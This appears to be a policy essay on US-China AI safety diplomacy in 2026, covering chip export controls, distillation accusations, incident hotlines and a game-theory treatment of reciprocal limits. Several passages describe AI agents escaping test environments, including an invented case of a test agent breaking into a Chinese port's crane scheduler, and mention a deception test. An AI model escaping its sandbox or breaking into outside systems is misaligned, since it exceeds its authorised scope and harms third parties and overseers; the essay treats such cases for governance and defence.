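Choosing an easier subject would also help. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people from unofficial AI dialogues. They rated twelve topics for importance and for the chance that official talks would make progress. Chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk scored highest overall. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software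 better than even odds of progress. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions, and Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals.

The United States already has experts suited to talks on weapons risks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. They could explain to Chinese officials how to run such a program without giving weapons secrets to the AI company, though they could not show them the tests.

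### Vocabulary, access and travel

In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such words can mean either protecting users or protecting a country's technology from foreign threats. Negotiators can largely prevent this confusion by writing definitions and examples into an agreement, and they can start from the unofficial glossaries.

Access to models is harder to settle. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot properly assess a system without access to it, but in Washington this can sound like a request for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. A joint test like the deception test described earlier would avoid this problem, because laboratories would run it on their own computers.

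Researchers may also stay away from talks because they fear that attending will cause them trouble. Xiao recommends that they meet online or in a third country. American rules give Chinese researchers some reason to worry. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred graduate students and researchers it linked to China's strategy of sharing civilian technology with its military. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety network, on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. An American engineer could still discuss published papers with the academy but would generally need a licence to send it unpublished testing software.

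Bucknall and colleagues' data end in 2022, so it is unclear how much these problems have reduced joint research. Meeting in Singapore would solve a visa problem, but it wouldn't reassure an engineer whose employer fears sanctions. The two governments could help by promising in writing that attending an approved safety meeting will not count against anyone's visa application.

### Chip export controls

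The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the ban by renting those chips at a data centre in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Data centres and chip exporters must also check who owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Exporters need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

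The rule could slow Chinese companies' model releases. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people cited by Reuters in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). One of them said the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

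Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

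The US Treasury is in charge of the talks and also helped write the restrictions. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. When Bessent proposes sharing safety methods, Chinese officials know that his department has just tried to limit how many models their companies can train.

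Preparation can prevent some surprises. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But companies could use such a pause to stockpile chips or sign long rental contracts. Trump has said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might already have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chips that may have reached China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

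### Accusations of distillation

Distillation can save a developer much of the cost of research. A company might put a million programming questions to an American model, then train its own on the answers. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fraudulent accounts and said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

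The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation was common practice, including in the United States. The ministry is right that the technique is common. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that major companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones and that academics often use the technique too. But the ministry's point about common practice does not address the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to copy competitors' models.

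China's Ministry of Commerce also argued that Chinese models came out very soon after leading American ones and that some were better in certain respects. This is weak evidence against copying, because a company can distil an American model's previous version. An anonymous source familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's flagship model. This is some evidence that distillation mattered to Z.ai, since the safeguards would probably not have delayed a company that didn't rely on it.

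Sanctions on Z.ai and StepFun could make safety talks harder by cutting off some of the Chinese engineers most willing to discuss dangerous models. Senior people at both companies have signed statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

An agreement on distillation would also be hard to enforce. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule against using false identities to buy access to a model would be easier to apply. For example, American companies could show that 5,000 accounts shared the same payment details, but they would still have to prove who controlled them.

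### Cyberattacks and the fear of exposing weaknesses

Each government sees the other's models as a cyber threat. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but AsiaOne's report included no evidence from him. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had already warned about Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

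Discussing defences can reveal a country's weaknesses. At a recent meeting, American delegates warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, for protection against AI, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The advice was sound, because a system built to block websites would not stop an AI agent already running on a hospital's computers. But if the Chinese officials had explained how they protect hospitals, they would also have told the Americans how to attack those hospitals.

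Chinese officials would have reason to fear that talks could expose their country's weaknesses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, as saying that talks help Americans understand China's progress, failures and vulnerabilities, and even "how to exploit" them. Negotiators can reduce this risk by discussing an attack on an invented hospital network, much as the unofficial dialogues used invented crises. They could compare how quickly each side would detect the attack and whom it would call, without describing any real system.

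### Is safety a pretext for containment?

Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that Washington uses AI safety to hold China back. One Chinese expert, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, warned against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. A blog affiliated with China's state broadcaster objected to any single country or company defining model safety for everyone else. Pakistan's foreign minister also warned at the UN Security Council against using safety measures to deny countries technology, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

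The November chip rule gives this suspicion some support. The Commerce Department wrote that the rule would make it harder for companies from restricted countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The rule does not distinguish between a model that can attack power stations and one that designs medicines. The department justified it on national security grounds and did not cite any particular danger in a Chinese model.

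But the suspicion is much weaker for the measures now under discussion. An incident channel would not restrict what DeepSeek could train. Testing would slow a company only if the results could delay a release, and American companies would face the same delay if both governments adopted that rule. MacCarthy and Schonander say explicitly that safety talks should not be used to limit Chinese capabilities. American negotiators could make this position more credible by first proposing measures that place the same burden on their own companies.

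### Politics in Washington

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). That same week Bessent proposed an incident channel with China. The positions are compatible, because a channel between two governments does not create a global regulator. But an American official who went further and proposed common limits on frontier models could appear to be defying the president.

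The administration also cites competition with China to argue against regulation at home, according to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026). This limits what Bessent can offer. He cannot credibly ask Chinese companies to accept a duty to test their models before release if American companies have no such duty.

Congress is pressing for tougher measures. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. If that proposal became law, Bessent could promise Beijing a chip licence and lawmakers could then object. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. Their recommendations include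 penalising such extraction (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

American companies also disagree about China. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Nikkei that the leading laboratories take a harder line than the rest of the industry, which makes it hard to agree on a single negotiating position.

A narrow agreement would give opponents less to object to, though better preparation will not remove this opposition. Members of Congress who want stricter chip controls could still support a telephone line for reporting a runaway AI agent. Kimmel also suggests asking companies, researchers and other interested people for written comments before talks, as the administration did for its new trade board with China. Officials would then learn about objections before promising anything.

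### Competing international bodies

China wants the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization to shape global AI rules. It launched the latter in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world. Asia Society expects Beijing's preference for these bodies to influence any talks with Washington.

The dispute over who should govern AI worldwide is less of an obstacle than it appears, because the two governments can still agree on whom to contact after an accident. Shortly before the September talks, the United States asked the G20 to write no AI rules, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles. In September, China agreed to an incident channel with the United States without requiring a role for the UN. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping China's new organisation, and a possible American-led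 coalition, separate from the bilateral talks.

The disagreement would matter more if the two countries wanted others to adopt their rules. Some Chinese experts object to AI governance by a closed group of technological powers. Poorer countries might object for the same reason if the United States and China wrote a standard alone and asked everyone else to sign it.

### Must export controls stay off the agenda?

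McGuire wants talks limited to safety, alongside much tighter chip controls, a policy he calls "maximum pressure". MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chip controls off the agenda, but they reject bargaining altogether. Kimmel would leave the controls to economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them.

Others think a serious safety agreement may require a trade. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that he supported chip export controls in 2023 because he thought they might keep China from building frontier AI. He now thinks the controls have failed and that Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The Carnegie Endowment calls this kind of deal "chips for safety". Triolo warns that tightening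 controls while accusing China of theft will make technical talks harder.

The events of autumn 2026 offer a rough test.

| American action | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 8 September: three agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | The governments talk about AI on 20 September and agree on an incident channel days later |
| October: federal civilian agencies are told to stop using DeepSeek's products | China's Commerce Ministry protests but asks Washington to "make good use of" the AI dialogue |
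| 16 November: new chip rule | Trump and Xi meet on 19 November, and Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety |

The October order also covered other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). China's reply, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), is the clearest evidence that Beijing can object to a restriction without abandoning the talks.

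Pressure has not ended the dialogue so far, but no one has confirmed that the November exchange took place, and Beijing could slow the work without announcing it. China has also had to give up little in the talks. It lost nothing important by accepting an incident channel, so its acceptance does not show that it would accept limits on its strongest models while the United States tightens chip controls.

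Officials also cannot keep the AI dialogue entirely separate from chip controls, because they hold it as part of the trade negotiations, and loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. But they can avoid making one depend on the other. A Chinese official should be able to report a runaway AI agent even if talks about chips collapsed earlier that day.

Washington may eventually have to offer something in return for commitments that require more sacrifice from China, but such a trade would be hard to design. Washington already allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Beijing would probably want more advanced chips, or renewed access to rented ones. Renting would be the safer concession, because a data centre's operator can cut off a customer if China breaks its promise, whereas nobody can recall chips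 already delivered to China. But by then the customer might have finished training its model, and Washington would still need a way to detect the breach.

### Does dialogue help the country that is behind?

Writing before the May summit, McGuire put China about eight months behind the United States in AI and said Beijing saw safety talks as a way to obtain technology and close the gap. He argued that China would not accept real limits while it thought it could catch up. He said tighter controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and China might then fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously.

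In a policy memo in May, Anthropic gave another reason to preserve the lead. If Chinese models caught up, it argued, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and spend less time on safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that does not make the argument wrong.

The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai support McGuire's claim that restrictions can slow Chinese developers, but they do not show that China will negotiate once it is further behind. Its conduct on nuclear weapons suggests the opposite. China has far fewer than the United States, yet Kimmel observes that it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. McGuire himself cites China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control. A wider gap in AI might therefore lead Beijing to spend more on its own chips before it agrees to discuss limits.

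Da Wei, who directs CISS at Tsinghua, argues instead that Beijing now regards itself as an equal and worries less that American containment will stop its development, and that this confidence encourages restraint. This is also hard to prove, and a confident China might see no need for concessions. Both arguments depend on what Chinese leaders believe about the gap, and outsiders cannot observe those beliefs.

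Whether talks help the weaker side depends on what the two sides exchange. A precise method for drawing out a model's hacking ability could help a Chinese laboratory improve its next model, while a telephone number and an agreed definition of an emergency could not. Chu argues that Americans would also learn from the talks. They have less public information about safety tests at Chinese companies than about those at American ones. If a Chinese laboratory improved its tests after a meeting and kept a dangerous model from criminals, American hospitals would be safer, even if China had learned more from the meeting.

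Critics also fear that China will use long negotiations to delay new restrictions. Kimmel takes this seriously and adds that either government might want to talk and do nothing. In the autumn, Washington issued the chip rule three days before a summit, which suggests that talks need not delay restrictions. If Trump is right about Megaspeed, though, concern for the relationship did delay one. Washington can guard against this by giving each round a small task with a deadline, such as naming its duty officers by the end of January, and by refusing to postpone other decisions while it waits.

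## How could a discussed principle become a norm both sides keep?

Suppose American and Chinese officials agree that an AI agent under test must never get into other people's computers. They could agree on this easily, because no government wants such accidents. But the principle would become a norm only when engineers in both countries changed how they run tests.

Turning a discussed principle into a norm both sides keep takes five steps. First, the governments define the conduct the principle covers, such as whether an agent that only reads a public website has escaped its test environment. Second, each government announces that it accepts the principle. Third, each writes it into domestic rules that require companies to isolate their test computers and report escapes. Fourth, the governments exchange evidence, such as how many agents escaped last year and how long each remained outside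 its test environment. Fifth, they agree on how to respond to a breach, perhaps with a private request for an explanation, followed by a public complaint if none comes.

Governments can take these steps in another order, but skipping one causes trouble later. Trump and Xi skipped the definition in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A company can't comply with a guardrail that nobody has defined, and neither government could show that the other had broken it.

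| Step | Alignment | Surveillance and predictive policing | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Scientists have signed common red lines, but the governments have no common text | None | An international standard defines it, but the two expert glossaries differ |
| Parallel statements | Both governments endorse human control in general terms | Only broad UN wording | Only broad UN wording |
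| Domestic rules | Mostly voluntary in both countries | Both have rules, with wide exceptions for security | Binding in some areas, such as lending |
| Exchange of evidence | Published research, but no confirmed official exchange | None | Published research only |
| Response to breaches | None agreed | American sanctions, which China rejects | None agreed |

Of the three topics, the two governments have made the most progress on alignment, though mostly as part of the wider idea of human control. China's readout of the September summit affirmed that idea (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*), and Xi repeated it in Shenzhen. Domestic rules are the next gap, because the American order on testing models before release is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities.

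US and Chinese officials have hardly discussed explainability, but a rejected borrower in either country already has a legal right to reasons. Experts could therefore start by comparing how banks apply the existing rules, without waiting for a summit. Predictive policing has not reached the first step toward a shared norm, because the two governments have never tried to describe together what they might limit.

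### Parallel or reciprocal commitments

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours "parallel" action, in which each country does what it would do anyway and tells the other about it. MacCarthy and Schonander base their proposal for unconditional sharing on this design. They say the talks should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms", and they would consider red lines and limits on releases only after a gradual process had restored some trust.

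Chris McGuire wants something closer to a bargain, in which each country accepts a limit on condition that the other does too. He expects safety agreements to constrain China's AI development somewhat and is willing to accept modest constraints on American capabilities in return.

MacCarthy and Schonander read the 2024 nuclear statement as a parallel commitment. Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce it, but neither made human control of nuclear weapons depend on the other's promise. The history supports this reading, since the United States had made the commitment without China two years earlier. The statement also seems to have outlasted Biden's presidency, as a speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that Trump had not rescinded it, as far as anyone knew.

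Nuclear weapons may be an unusually easy subject for this design. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field could have better prospects than those on other uses of AI or other nuclear questions. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the US could not get China to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence, but that China seemed more interested in talking about AI.

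A parallel commitment is weak because it covers only what both countries already want to do. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the 2024 statement overshadows the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make nuclear decisions. A person with full control of the launch could still act on a machine's mistake.

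*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. People supervised the work, so an attack on the ship would have complied with a rule that a human must take part in military decisions. A better rule would require analysts to label AI-written intelligence and confirm it from another source before anyone acts on it. Each military would have good reason to adopt that rule whatever the other did.

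### When would a country keep its word?

A simple game shows how the two designs differ. The invented numbers below show how much one country gains from each combination of choices. The other country faces the same numbers.

| This country | The other country | Gain if the limit suits each country anyway (parallel) | Gain if the limit is a sacrifice (reciprocal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | Keeps the limit | 3 | 3 |
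| Breaks it | Keeps it | 2 | 5 |
| Keeps it | Breaks it | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | 0 | 1 |

In the parallel case, a country does better by 1 if it keeps the limit, whatever its rival does. It still benefits from its rival's restraint, but it doesn't need to inspect its rival before restraining itself. The nuclear statement fits this pattern, because a country that gave a faulty machine control of its missiles would endanger itself too.

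In the reciprocal case, each country does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Two countries that meet only once would therefore both break the limit and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can do better. Suppose that after either country sees a breach, both abandon the limit for good. Let *w* be the value a government places on a gain next period, as a fraction of the value it places on the same gain now. Keeping the limit is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the limit is at least as good when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

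Slow detection makes restraint much harder to sustain. If a breach goes undetected for four periods, the cheating side gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every period after that. Restraint then lasts only if *w*⁴ is at least 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.84.

For a government that values each period at 0.8 times the one before, keeping the limit is worth 15. A breach is worth 9 if the rival notices it after one period, but about 16.8 if it stays hidden for four. If a period is three months, the same government would keep the limit under quarterly checks and break it under yearly ones. Research on verification could therefore do more for a reciprocal agreement than further promises would.

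The model assumes that governments can recognise a breach, but an escaped AI agent may look like a deliberate attack. If both countries permanently abandoned the limit after one such mistake, an accident would destroy the norm. A milder response, such as suspending a single exchange until the other side explains itself, would help the norm survive false alarms, but it would also deter cheating less.

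The model also assumes that the game goes on unchanged. If breaking a limit gave one country an AI system that greatly sped up its research, the advantage could be worth far more than 5, and the other country might never get a chance to respond. The model also treats each country as a single player, but an American company can ignore limits that the US government has promised to keep, and an official who leaves office next year may care little about what happens in the fourth period.

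Testing a model's hacking skill before release is mostly a parallel measure, because criminals with a dangerous model also threaten the country where it was built. Delaying open-weight releases and keeping models' reasoning readable need reciprocal limits, because a company could lose customers by doing either.

Predictive policing doesn't fit either design well, because neither government has much reason to make concessions in exchange for the other's restraint. China becomes no safer if American immigration officers stop using ELITE, and Americans gain little security if police in Gansu stop using DeepSeek to predict risks. Export rules are a partial exception, since each country might want to know what its rival is selling to foreign police.

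### What should the incident channel carry?

The incident channel is the proposal closest to becoming a regular practice, but it still lacks rules. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical fault for an attack, with potentially grave consequences. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that American policy leaves open the use of nuclear weapons against some severe non-nuclear attacks, which may include cyberattacks.

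The existing lines between the two countries lack AI experts and are too slow, because an AI agent can do a great deal of damage before officials can talk. Officials must give 48 hours' notice to use the defence telephone link, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

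#### What to report

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This sensibly excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. But it might also exclude the June intrusion into Australia's health statistics service, which apparently exposed no patient records. The Chinese government would want to know at once about a similar intrusion into one of its ministries, even if the agent did no damage.

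The channel therefore needs another trigger: an AI system breaking into computers in the other country, whatever harm it does. Theft of a frontier model's weights should also count if the thieves could use the model across borders. Xiao would also include newly found vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour by frontier models. Those subjects suit a monthly technical meeting better, because a duty officer who receives 40 alerts a week may overlook the one about a power station.

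Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary and to exclude hostile acts that investigators have traced to a state. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but it works only if the governments know about incidents they could report. Al-Sayed compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the round-the-clock offices that Washington and Moscow have used since the late 1980s to notify each other under arms control agreements. Those governments owned the missiles they reported on, whereas private companies run frontier models, and some of the recent break-ins came to light only because the companies chose to report them. So both countries would need a domestic rule requiring developers to tell their government about an incident within, say, two hours of discovering it.

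#### Who answers, and how fast

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the US State Department run the American end with CAISI's help, because the department already runs the American nuclear centre and CAISI knows the developers. They suggest that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, run the Chinese end, with either in the lead. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen.

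The choice is reasonable, but it departs from the present arrangement, in which the US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry manage the dialogue. Bessent could keep leading the negotiations while the State Department covers the night shift. Each duty officer would also need standing permission to confirm an alert and answer a fixed list of factual questions, because otherwise a message that arrived in seconds might wait until morning for a minister to respond.

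The following deadlines would be a reasonable start.

| Message | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | One hour after the government learns of the incident | When it began, which systems it has affected, which internet addresses the AI system is using and whether it is still running |
| Acknowledgement | 30 minutes after the alert | The duty officer's name and any urgent questions |
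| First report | Six hours after the alert | The system's intended task, what it has done and how to block it |
| Updates | Every 12 hours until the incident ends | New facts and corrections |
| Review | 30 days after it ends | The cause and what the developer has changed |

The sender should send the first alert without waiting to learn the cause, because an early message marked "cause unknown" is more useful than a complete explanation that arrives after the other country has retaliated.

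#### What to withhold

A government could withhold the model's weights, the methods that bring out its best hacking performance, and weaknesses in its own networks, but it would have to share the addresses and accounts the agent was using, because the victim would need them to find the agent. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

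The case is harder to handle if the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software. If the sender described the flaw, the other country could protect its hospitals, but it could also use the flaw to attack hospitals elsewhere before it was fixed. The sender could immediately explain how to block the intrusion, for example by switching off a particular feature, and describe the flaw once the software's maker had released a patch.

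#### Accident or attack?

No message can prove that an intrusion was an accident, because an attacker could send the same message. The receiving country can look for evidence that is hard to fake. An alert that arrives before the victim notices anything suggests an accident, since few attackers give themselves away. So does an agent that stops within minutes of the sender's promise to stop it. Investigators can also compare the agent's actions with its supposed task. For example, an agent looking for test answers has little reason to copy naval plans or install a backdoor.

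The channel should not give anyone immunity, and the victim should remain free to block the agent, investigate and complain through other means. Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments over who was responsible out of the channel. This would help the duty officers keep talking about facts while their governments argued.

### An invented incident

Suppose an American company tests an AI agent by asking it to find a file in a simulated port network. An engineer has accidentally left an internet connection open. The agent mistakes a real container terminal in Ningbo, China, for part of the exercise. It breaks in and restarts the server that schedules the cranes.

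Forty minutes later the cranes stop, and the terminal's staff see traffic from a data centre in Virginia. After 90 minutes the company notices, cuts off the agent and tells CAISI. The American duty officer sends an alert half an hour later, listing three addresses the agent used. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges it and replies that the terminal's staff have seen four. The company checks its records and finds that the fourth address isn't its own.

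Chinese officials now know from the alert that the main intrusion came from a company's test and has ended, and the terminal can block the agent's three addresses and restart its cranes. But they don't know who is behind the fourth address, and the American duty officer may not know either. It could belong to a criminal who happened to be there already or to an American intelligence agency using the confusion as cover. Beijing still has to investigate it in the usual way.

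The design could fail in several places. Under current American rules, the company could spend two days consulting its lawyers before telling anyone, and the alert would come far too late. In China, the terminal might report the attack to the security services, who might not tell the duty officer. Regular drills would expose both problems before a real emergency.

An accident involving an open-weight model would be even harder to handle. If someone in Brazil downloaded a Chinese model and an agent running on it broke into an American port's computer systems, the Chinese developer would have no records of what the agent had done and no way to stop it. Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing, and could offer little more through the channel than general advice on how the model usually behaves.

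The false report about the Chinese ship also falls outside this design, because no AI system had broken into anything. American commanders could have checked the report by asking Beijing about the ship, but a military line would have been better for that. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The people who answer each line should know how to reach those on the other.

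### What earlier agreements achieved

According to an article in Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington depended on a telegraph runner to get messages to Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The US and Soviet governments set up a direct line for written messages the following year. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the line to tell Moscow why. The message removed a reason for alarm, though nobody can prove that Soviet commanders would otherwise have misread the flight.

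The line between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence link unused in 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing seems to treat contact partly as something it can withdraw to show displeasure, and the equipment was probably not the problem. An AI channel should therefore carry routine messages every week, so that officials are used to answering and any silence is visibly a decision.

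Before the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet ships harassed each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement committed both navies to keeping clear of each other's formations, signalling their intentions, and not simulating attacks by aiming weapons. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage. The agreement worked as well as it did because it named specific acts that a captain could avoid and gave both navies a regular way to raise complaints.

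The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but it did not prevent the aircraft collision near Hainan three years later, and China suspended the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still treat the agreement as a model. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in attending. The record supports the more modest hope that talks can resume after a political quarrel stops them.

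Missile defence is a better precedent for the expert dialogues. In the 1960s, American scientists used the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers, to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each country would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Soviet leaders were not convinced at first. When American officials made the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he answered that defence was moral. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

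The scientists probably helped by making the argument familiar in Moscow before diplomats needed it. The treaty also came about because missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and because Soviet leaders wanted to stop an American system that might outdo their own. It lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. This suggests that unofficial talks on AI can help slowly, which may be too slow if models improve greatly within months.

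The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi against stealing trade secrets through hacking is the closest test of a promise about computers. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected were based in China. It counted about 60 network break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016, eight months after the agreement. The agreement may have kept the number low for a while, but it can't have started the decline, which began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. At that time, the United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

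The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was violating the 2015 agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied stealing commercial secrets. The agreement had included regular talks and a hotline, but the governments had not settled what would count as proof of a breach or what the injured country could do about it.

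FireEye's figures are useful because they start before the promise was made, and an AI norm would need the same kind of baseline. If the two governments agreed to keep AI agents inside their tests, developers should first report how many tests they ran in the previous year and how many agents escaped. Otherwise, a government that announced three escapes in 2027 could not show whether its companies had become more careful or had stopped counting.
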